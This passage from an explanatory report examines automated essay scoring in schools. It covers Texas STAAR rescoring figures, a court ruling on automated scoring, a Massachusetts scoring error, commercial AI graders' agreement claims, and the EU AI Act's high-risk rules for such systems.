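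Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reported that thousands of reading results improved after people rescored the answers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), Texas schools made 64,489 rescoring requests in spring 2026, up from 21,620 a year earlier, and more than 13,300 scores rose. Computers had originally given 58% of the scores that rose, and people had given the other 42%.

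These figures don't show that the engine is worse than human graders. If computers had scored three-quarters of the answers that schools submitted, about 16% of the computer scores would have risen, compared with 35% of the human ones. The actual mix may have been different, and people may have scored the harder answers. Schools also choose answers whose scores look too low, and such scores tend to rise on a second reading even if the first grader was unbiased.

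A Texas court considered similar evidence in a case brought by school districts. In Dallas, about a third of the resubmitted tests got higher scores, according to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. The court still ruled against the districts, accepting the state's expert evidence on the validity and reliability of automated scoring. Its chief justice wrote that questions of this kind don't lend themselves to precise scores.

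*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* reports that a technical problem in Massachusetts in 2025 led to wrong scores on about 1,400 of 750,000 essays. A teacher in Lowell noticed the discrepancies in mid-July. One essay's score rose from 0 to 6 out of 7 on review. The testing contractor, Cognia, rescored the affected essays and checked random batches of others.

This error would barely have changed average agreement. Even if all 1,400 scores had been off by six points, they would have added only (1,400 / 750,000) × 6² = 0.067 to the mean squared gap. If the scores have a variance of 2, the mean squared gap expected by chance is about 4, so QWK would fall by less than 0.02. A testing program therefore needs a way to find individual errors as well as a good average. With a decomposed scorer, software could flag essays whose answers conflict, such as a 0 for the whole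 essay alongside a "high" for its evidence. This check wouldn't catch a fault that affected every answer in the same way.

Teachers also use commercial graders on their own. EdTech Chronicle's *CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point of TEA* (2026), a company announcement, reports that the product scored 98.3% of 1,764 official responses within one point of the state's score. Agreement within one point is a weak standard on a short scale. In Xiong and colleagues' test, the ordinary instruction with examples put 91% of sixth-grade stories within one point of the human score but matched it on only 43%. At universities, Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports that researchers found language models to be an unreliable guide to student performance. Those models graded too generously, while the ones that graded English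 learners were too harsh, so a validity argument from one setting may not hold in another.

As of December 2026, no testing program appears to have published an account of official grades computed from a language model's answers to sub-questions. The nearest operational example is e-rater, which has a readable formula but doesn't get its features from a language model. Navvy, a newer classroom product, relies on narrow judgements but gives feedback rather than grades. NCME's *Distilling LLM Error Judgments into Small, Calibrated Models for K–12 Writing Feedback* (2026) describes how Navvy uses small models trained on a language model's judgements to highlight passages with errors in conventions.

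### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, including when the results guide a student's further learning. This category includes essay scorers, whether they use one overall score or many sub-questions. The developer of a high-risk system must manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. Schools and other users must assign competent people to oversee it.

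The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as education. The Act doesn't require a particular scoring method. A readable formula could make human oversight easier, but the developer would still have to show that the system is accurate enough for its purpose.
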